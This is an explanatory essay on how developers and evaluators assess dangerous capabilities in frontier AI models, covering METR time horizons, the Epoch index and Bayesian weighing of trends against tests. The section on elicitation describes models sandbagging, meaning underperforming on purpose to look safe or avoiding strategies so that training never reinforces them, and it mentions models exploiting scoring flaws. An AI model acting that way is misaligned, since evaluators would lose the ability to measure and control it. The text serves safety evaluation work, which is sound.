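# Trends from earlier models and tests of the new model in dangerous capability assessment

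## What is assessed, and the two kinds of evidence

A dangerous capability assessment is a judgment about whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety policies for these assessments, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Shortly before releasing a new model, developers assess whether it crosses one of these thresholds, sometimes together with outside evaluators.

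A narrow assessment can still be difficult, because thresholds describe effects in the world, which do not correspond to a particular test score. One typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another comes from the policy that Anthropic put into effect in July 2026. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of the research is a plausible cause.

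Most assessments cover four threat areas. In biology and chemistry, a model might guide people without specialist training through making a weapon. In cybersecurity, it might find and exploit software flaws faster than teams of human experts. Automated AI research could produce more capable models before safeguards for them are ready. Autonomous operation means a model acts for long periods without human direction, and in the worst case copies itself and adapts outside human control.

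### From a threat to a decision

An assessment starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm and what now stands in their way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares what an actor needs to cause harm to the rungs of a ladder. A model matters if it supplies a rung the actor is missing. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs and a lone novice has few, so the same model can be nearly irrelevant to the state and important to the novice. A model can provide an explanation of uranium enrichment but not the centrifuges.

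Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, since they cannot have volunteers build a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer already considers safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests a single skill that experts consider a barrier, such as troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. A threat simulation has people attempt a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without it, and compares the two groups' results. A simulation costs far more than a benchmark but depends less on having guessed the right bottleneck.

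The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators improve the prompts, allow longer runs and sometimes train a version that refuses fewer requests, because a motivated attacker could often get around the refusals. They also choose a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. With a scaffold, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again. The choice of scaffold can noticeably change the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the same tasks on two software setups and estimated the ability of OpenAI's o3, on a scale explained below, at 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other. The uncertainty around each figure was wide, but METR (2026) also compared the results task by task and found a statistically significant advantage for the first setup.

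METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how test runs produce a score. METR first does elicitation on a small development set, then runs the model six independent times on every task in a larger test set. Before producing a score, it cleans the results by checking for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring or ran short of its budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

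Comparing the score with the threshold takes the most judgment. Evaluators often rely on rule-out tests, which are easier than the dangerous task, so failing one is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If novices with the model's help still perform well below expert level on a key laboratory skill, a developer can argue that the skill remains a barrier. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, because the harder parts of the task remain untested. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reflects this asymmetry by calling for in-depth tests with fuller elicitation when preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. The review gave this part of the framework only half marks because the framework offers no evidence that the elicitation would match what real attackers might try.

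Rule-out tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer shows how capable they are. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, is the standard example. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and the newsletter Understanding AI points out that differences within such a narrow range could be random noise. Once every new model scores high on a rule-out test, the test can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them, and the developer needs a harder test or a different kind of argument.

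At the end someone decides: release the model, release it with stronger safeguards, test further or hold it back.

### What tests and trends leave open

Model-specific evidence consists of the results of those tests and anything else evaluators learn from using and inspecting the model. The other kind of evidence is the base rate, which is what earlier models lead evaluators to expect of a new model before anyone tests it. The base rate may be a frequency, such as how many models of this size passed a certain test, or a trend.

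A test typically gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have chosen a poor scaffold, stopped too early or tested a model that was holding back. Testing that shows less than the model can do is called underelicitation, and its extent can't be determined from a low score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore proposes that developers publish a capability figure explicitly as a lower bound, together with the conditions of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a capability claim without those conditions as a claim about a testing configuration. The bound also rises after release as users find better prompts and build better tools, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends adding a margin or an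 expiry date to the result.

The lower bound applies only to the tested task, though, and success on that task can overstate the risk of real harm. One reason, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), is that a task defined precisely enough to serve as a benchmark is also defined precisely enough for developers to train on, so benchmark scores can overstate ability on messier work. In a biology study that CSIS cites, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants attempted laboratory work in another trial, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage procedure. Someone who had seen only the first result would probably have overestimated the danger.

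A trend is available before the new model exists, and it pools many models, so one botched test has a limited effect. But it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and a new training method can make that assumption false without any sign in the earlier data. Faults in the earlier tests also affect the trend. If evaluators underelicited every past model, the scores and the line through them are both too low.

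Drawing a trend requires a scale that can measure both weak and strong models. Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly for that. Two scales that avoid this problem recur in the cases below.

### The 50% time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the first of these scales for METR. It measures the difficulty of a task by the time that a human expert needs for it. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. At the short end was a multiple-choice question about which file is a shell script (three seconds); one of the long tasks was to speed up a program for testing stock trades (eight hours). The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100%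 on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Their formula rearranges to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task. The two numbers to estimate are β, which sets how steeply success falls off, and h. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon: the length of task at which the model has a predicted even chance.

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on half-hour tasks, 5 of 10 on two-hour tasks and 2 of 10 on eight-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve has h = 2 hours and β = 1, and it passes through all three points (for the half-hour tasks, 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%). The 50% horizon is two hours. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is half an hour. This fourfold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

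A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled newcomer would need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. People who know the work can also be much faster than newcomers. On a set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

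The scale is less precise than the published decimals suggest, especially at the top. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. It later marked every measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. The scale is also uneven lower down. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

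Errors in human completion times affect the growth rate of time horizons less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) propagated the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors move all models' horizons in the same direction, so they matter less for forecasts, which depend heavily on the growth rate, than for comparisons of a model's horizon with a threshold.

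A forecast from early 2026 ran into both problems. In January, Cotra extended the time horizon trend to the end of the year, got somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median guess to 24 in case growth had sped up. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and called her forecasts much too conservative. Yet the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the task suite. The model was probably above the trend, but the test could not show by how much.

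METR has since added longer tasks, which raise the ceiling on what its suite can measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), however, the human times in the November 2026 suite are mostly estimates, and this makes the measurements somewhat less solid. The full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

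### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI and does without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, the statistics with which examiners estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together, from the same answers. Each model m gets a capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

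score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. An invented example with two benchmarks and three models shows how the method links models that never took the same test. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0 by convention.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | untested (predicted 5%) | 0 |
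| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | untested (predicted 98%) | 73% | 4 |

P's 50% on the easy benchmark puts it at 0, and Q's 88% puts it at 2. Q scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, which the formula gives for a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. R's 73% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit above that, at 4. The hard benchmark's difficulty and R's position both depend on Q's scores, because Q is the only model tested on both benchmarks.

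Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. They also estimated the slopes, and chose the values that minimized the squared errors. Their estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions (the public index uses a different scaling), so only comparisons between models are meaningful.

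The paper acknowledges that giving each model one number is a strong simplification. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images. This is the main limitation for dangerous capabilities, because a model could have an ordinary score on the index and still be unusually good at, for example, finding software flaws. A high score does not guarantee competence at everyday work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI on Epoch's own tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

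The two scales agree fairly well. Capability on the Epoch scale accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. But both rely largely on tasks with checkable answers, so they may miss the same capabilities.

### The cost of each error

An evaluator who judges a dangerous model safe exposes the public to harm that may be irreversible, and if the model's weights are openly downloadable, the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards. Judging a safe model dangerous is a less dramatic error, but it also harms people by restricting their access to the model. In cybersecurity, those people are often defenders. CSIS cites the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. False alarms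 also reduce trust, since customers and governments have less reason to heed the next warning if the last few proved unfounded.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lean towards testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. That is surely right about tests, which take some weeks and money. It doesn't settle how readily a developer should restrict a model, because a needless restriction has worse consequences than a needless test.

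Suppose that a missed danger would do 20 times as much harm as a needless restriction, and that restricting the model would prevent the harm from the danger. Restricting is then the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the ratio is 3 to 1, the threshold is 25%. Nobody knows the ratio for any threat area, and it surely differs between a pandemic and a wave of software break-ins. But at a ratio near 20 to 1, a developer would restrict a model it believes is probably harmless, and a test that merely fails to find danger would often be too weak to change that decision.

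## Combining a trend with a test result: the arithmetic

When the trend points one way and the test another, an evaluator needs a method for weighing them. The standard one is Bayes' rule. It starts from the odds of a claim before the new evidence arrives. It then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The product is the odds after the evidence. The probabilities before and after are the prior and the posterior. For a claim D, such as "this model has the dangerous ability", and evidence E, the rule is

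P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not D) × P(not D)]

where P(D | E) means the probability of D given E. The four worked examples below are invented, with figures that keep the sums short.

### A failed test

**Example 1.** Suppose that 30% of capable models and all incapable ones fail a test, and that a new model fails it. Earlier models justify a 10% prior that the new model has the ability. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are capable and 30 of those fail, as do all 900 incapable ones. So 30 of the 930 failures are capable models, and the posterior probability that the new model has the ability is about 3%. With a 50% prior, 150 of 650 failures are capable models, and the posterior is about 23%.

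The test and its result are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the prior. A different prior can reverse the decision. A 20-to-1 ratio of harms gives a 5% cut-off, at which the developer with the 10% prior would release the model and the one with the 50% prior would restrict it.

A second failed test of the same quality would lower the 23% to about 8%, provided that its misses were independent of the first test's. If both tests used the same poor scaffold, the second failure might add no information.

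### A trend and a reading on one scale

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the calculations below express them as doublings from one hour. A horizon of 2 hours is 1 doubling, 4 hours is 2 and 16 hours is 4.

**Example 2.** The trend predicts a 4-hour horizon, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The test reads 2 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. Bayes' rule weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. That gives the trend a weight of 4 and the test a weight of 1:

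(4 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 1.8 doublings, or about 3.5 hours

The test result was half of what the trend predicted, yet it lowered the estimate by only an eighth. The assumed test error of one doubling is large but close to the error in real tests. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings.

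**Example 3.** Past test results were one doubling too low on average, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The evaluator therefore corrects the 2-hour result to 4 hours. This matches the trend's prediction, so the combined estimate returns to 4 hours whatever the weights.

That correction is right only if the trend doesn't have the same fault. If the evaluators fitted the trend to uncorrected scores, its 4-hour prediction is also one doubling too low and should be 8 hours. Combining 8 hours with the corrected reading of 4 hours gives about 7 hours, twice the answer in Example 2.

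**Example 4.** The evaluator now allows for a trend break. There is a 90% chance that the model follows the trend, with a horizon centred on 4 hours, and a 10% chance of a break, with a horizon centred on 16 hours and the same spread of half a doubling. The test, with its usual error of one doubling, reads 16 hours. Under either hypothesis, the variance of the reading is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The reading is exactly what the break predicts and two doublings above what the trend predicts, so the likelihood ratio is

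e^(2² / (2 × 1.25)) = e^1.6 ≈ 5

The prior odds of 1 to 9 become about 5 to 9, so the probability of a break rises from 10% to about 35%. It is still more likely that the model is near the trend and the test result was too high. A test with half the error would have raised the probability of a break to about 86%.

A single best estimate would hide what the evaluator now believes. If the model follows the trend, its horizon is probably near 5 hours, and if the trend has broken, it is probably near 16. Averaging the two gives about 8 hours, which is not the most likely value under either explanation. For a danger threshold of 12 hours, the 35% probability that the trend has broken matters most.

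### What breaks the simple sum

The examples treat the trend and the reading as independent evidence, but METR takes both from the same set of tasks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR describes the uncertainty in its different measurements as "highly correlated", because much of it comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the model's horizon rose by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by the same percentage. Shared errors like this, like errors in the human times, matter most for comparisons with a fixed threshold. Suppose that in Example 2 the trend and the reading also shared an error with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best estimate would still be 3.5 hours, but the 95% range would widen from 1.9–6.4 hours to roughly 0.8–15 hours.

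Some errors affect only one model. When METR recalculated its horizons without the publicly available tasks, most models moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of research engineering tasks on which the model had done unusually well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for the model. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without the failures on very easy tasks. More runs on the same tasks would not remove this kind of error.

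Trends also rest on few data points, and the choice of period changes the prediction. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated one doubling every 7 months and speculated, based on six models, that progress might have sped up in 2024. Later data put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. If a developer's last model had a 2-hour horizon and its next one arrives six months later, the slower rate predicts a horizon of 3.6 hours and the faster one 6.6 hours. That gap is wider than the standard deviation that Example 2 allowed the trend. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, as the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found. It also estimates that the published 80% horizons are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because METR's model ignores how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

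Choosing which models to include in the trend is a version of an old problem in statistics, the choice of reference class. METR faced it in autumn 2026 when measuring how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one with Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times with every developer's models included. METR offered two explanations for the gap, and the data did not show which was right. New kinds of model raise a similar problem. Ho and colleagues extrapolate growth of 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, but they note that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Before calculating anything, the evaluator has to judge whether older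 models still belong in the same trend.

The 10% prior in Example 4 also depends on a judgment like this. One way to get such a figure is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials. An evaluator who counts no breaks in six years gets 1 in 8 for the coming year, or about 6% for an upward break if the two directions are equally likely. A second evaluator, who counts the speed-up of 2024 as an upward break, has one in six years and gets 25%. After the 16-hour reading, the first would put the probability of a break at about 25% and the second at about 62%.

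A saturated test also weakens the evidence, because it cannot distinguish between models above its limit, which are the ones that most need testing. If the test in Example 4 could not measure beyond 4 hours, its result would be "4 hours or more". A model on the trend would produce that result half the time and a trend-breaking model nearly always, so the likelihood ratio would be about 2 and the probability of a break would rise only to 18%.

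The last difficulty is a prior that already contains the test. Studies with human participants can take months, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting how much a new model would help people cause harm from its scores on public benchmarks, using a regression fitted to older models:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the harmful uplift, each BM is a benchmark score and each β measures how strongly that benchmark predicts the uplift. The proposal is sensible and allows different benchmarks for biology and cybersecurity. But an evaluator who builds a prior this way and then cites the same benchmark scores as model-specific evidence counts the scores twice. In Example 4, treating one 16-hour reading as two independent ones would raise the probability of a break from 35% to about 62%. Faults in the benchmarks would also count twice. Some of these faults inflate the scores,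 such as test answers leaking into training data and developers optimizing for the benchmark, both of which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists alongside saturation.

### When elicitation can bound risk

Example 1 assumed a miss rate of 30%, but in a real assessment evaluators have to justify the figure. The most careful account of what that justification requires is *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Under its definition, a capability evaluation must produce an upper bound on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment, measured, for example, by the number of backdoors it inserts into company code in a month. To turn a test's lower bound into an upper bound, the evaluator replaces each unknown with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

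Evaluators use a red team, a group they pay to play the attacker, as a stand-in for human attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists, so if the red team cannot do something with the model, the terrorists probably cannot either. This reasoning holds only if the deployment does not change. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as attack methods improve, but no red team can stand in for everyone who might improve an openly downloadable model over the following years.

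The harder case is a model that performs worse in the test than it would in use. It might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to look safe. It might also have a trained aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate human methods where its own would work better. Redwood's first remedy is to test a version trained to help with everything. This training will probably remove a habit that appears across many tasks, such as refusing, but sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks could survive.

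The second remedy is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. For this to give a bound, two claims must hold:

- A model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
- Training then removes the underperformance.

The first claim can fail when tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks is collusion with other AI systems, a model that sandbags only on collusion will still score low on that task. The second claim can fail if the human demonstrations are worse than what the model could do by its own methods, or if the graders cannot recognize a better answer. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards successful attempts, a model might also avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never reinforces them.

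Developers can check their elicitation by training a model to underperform and then trying to recover the lost ability. Success is evidence of a low miss rate, but it provides little evidence about abilities the developers have never observed. Deliberately trained underperformance may also be easier to undo than underperformance that arises naturally.

Redwood also uses the trend to judge the test. A model that hides an ability might fall visibly below the trend, so a result close to it is some evidence that the test is sound, though weak evidence when the ability is hard to predict. METR thought sandbagging had not distorted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results partly because they roughly matched expectations. This reasoning is reasonable, but it makes the test less independent of the trend. A result far below the trend is evidence both that the model is weaker than expected and that the test is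 worse. An evaluator who lowers their estimate of the model without also trusting the test less will end up with an estimate that is too low.

### A formal model of danger testing

Redwood's argument concerns whether a given test reveals an ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, ask how the miss rate depends on the whole set of tests. They place danger on a single scale, y, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A model at true level yₜ fails every test above that level, so there are no false alarms. Below it, a sensitivity rate r(y) describes how well the tests cover each level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. From these assumptions it follows that the chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold y* is

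P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to yₜ

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can detect that the model has crossed the threshold. Testing will usually miss a model barely past the threshold, however good the tests below the threshold are. The 30% in Example 1 therefore depends on both the tests and the model.

The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With a low, even sensitivity, equivalent to a rate of 0.5 per unit of danger, the chance of missing the crossing by the time a model reaches 10 is just under 0.1, and the estimate of danger is about two units too low. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the exponent shrinks to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 0.4. Quadrupling the sensitivity below level 6 keeps that chance at around 0.1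 despite the same shortage of harder tests, because testing is dense between 5 and 6. If the threshold lies where the tests are sparse, the chance of a miss exceeds 0.8 in both cases.

Bayes' rule converts these miss rates into the probability that a model is past the threshold given that the tests found nothing. The priors below are again invented, and a model counts as dangerous if it has crossed the threshold.

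| Tests above the threshold | Chance of a miss | From a 10% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low but even coverage | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Sparse from just above the threshold | 40% | 4% | 29% |
| Sparse throughout | 80% | 8% | 44% |

In the bottom row the tests have barely changed anyone's mind, and a report that they found no dangerous ability would still be accurate.

In the simulations that reverse the pattern by concentrating tests above the threshold, with few up to level 6 and many beyond, evaluators badly underestimate the danger before the threshold and detect the crossing about one unit of progress later. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

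They also warn that an evaluator who uses past estimates of danger to decide where to build the next tests inherits the downward bias of those estimates, and the errors accumulate, especially if the prediction for the next model is too narrow. They add that an evaluator who anchors heavily on the trend is slower to recognize a turning point, even if their estimates have been good so far. In terms of Example 4, such an evaluator gave the trend break a prior near zero.

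The model's numbers are not estimates for any real test suite, because real tests do produce false positives and real dangers do not fall on a single scale. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that they could not readily infer sensitivity rates from them. So evaluators do not currently measure sensitivity, the most important input to the calculation.

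### How reports update in practice

Explicit Bayesian methods are well developed within a single test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) estimates a model's success rate from a small number of runs, starting from a prior that can be uniform or include earlier evidence about the model. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses six familiar models as anchors and calculates where a new one probably ranks among them; the uncertainty grows disproportionately with ten questions or fewer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model, in which results on related tasks inform one another, to decide when evaluators have run enough trials. All three concern the score, and evaluators usually move from the score to a conclusion about danger without explicit arithmetic.

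METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is among the most quantitative of its kind. METR gives confidence intervals and resamples past results to project a range of future horizons, but it gives no probability for a trend break, either before or after the test. It describes the model as an "on-trend improvement", says it "cannot rule out significant trend-breaks" in later models, and calls the overall risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI models over the next six months "very low".

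"On-trend" does not specify which trend is meant, or how far from it a model must be to count as off-trend. The measured horizon lay inside the 95% intervals of both the 7-month and the 4-month doubling trends. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 on the first trend and 8 on the second, so the same result is compatible with very different expectations for the next model. "Cannot rule out" is even vaguer, since it is true of both a 1% chance and a 30% chance. With the 16-hour reading from Example 4, a 1% prior for a trend break becomes about 5%, and a 30% prior becomes 68%.

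Other reports have the same gap. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of assurances that OpenAI completed for the GPT-5 evaluation. The answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, which in Bayesian terms means a lower miss rate, but the summary does not give the size of the increase. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by two of its models at "very low but not negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was also very low, and METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Without a figure, it is hard to tell how much more evidence would have been enough.

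The policies that these reports serve are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Forecasts have the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability Anthropic means by "we expect", since some of the company's statements suggest more than 50% and others don't clearly suggest that.

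In a case from August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording was as compatible with 1.2 as with 1.97, so it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives its verdict in words rather than numbers. It agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

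This reluctance is defensible because a precise posterior built on a guessed prior can look better founded than it is. The people with the most access may also not know how to combine the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain how to combine it. METR still gave a central estimate of about twice the earlier rate of progress, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. This is a posterior with stated uncertainty, but a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from the prior.

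Evaluators could be explicit without false precision by reporting the likelihood ratio and the posterior for several priors. In Example 4, they could report that the reading is five times more probable if the trend has broken than if it has held, which raises a 1% prior probability of a break to 5%, a 10% prior to 35% and a 30% prior to 68%. Readers could then agree on the strength of the test evidence even if they disagree about the prior.

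## GPT-3 to GPT-4: predicting a model from smaller ones

Between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), two of OpenAI's language models, the most precise source of a prior for a new model was the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to small models and extend to a larger one. Scaling laws worked very well for some quantities but predicted the wrong direction of change for others.

### What a scaling law predicts

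A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, and about 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half.

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power of the model's size, its training data and the length of its training. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare these to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: the loss improves steadily if the developer increases them together, and too little of one limits the gain from the others. The version that OpenAI later used for GPT-4 was

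L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computation spent on training, b is negative and c is a floor that no amount of computation removes. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in computation would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and a 10,000-fold increase would leave 40% of it.

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it can hide a large change on any one task. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. A model that went from hopeless to perfect at addition would lower its average loss by only a few millionths, too little to notice on the loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

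Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model got 8% right and the 175-billion model 80%. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% and the full 280-billion model scored 60%. They warned that harmful abilities could also appear suddenly as models grow, and that developers may not know which abilities to look for. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything.

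### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, by fitting the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was highly accurate.

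The other forecast concerned an actual skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate also followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose a model trained with 1/100,000 of the final model's computation has a typical pass rate of 1%, and one trained with 1/1,000 has a rate of 5%. The negative logarithms of these rates are 4.6 and 3.0, so a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.65. Extrapolating this trend over the remaining thousandfold increase gives a negative logarithm of about 1.6, which corresponds to a pass rate of 21%.

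OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The report describes the prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate and the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full benchmark, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

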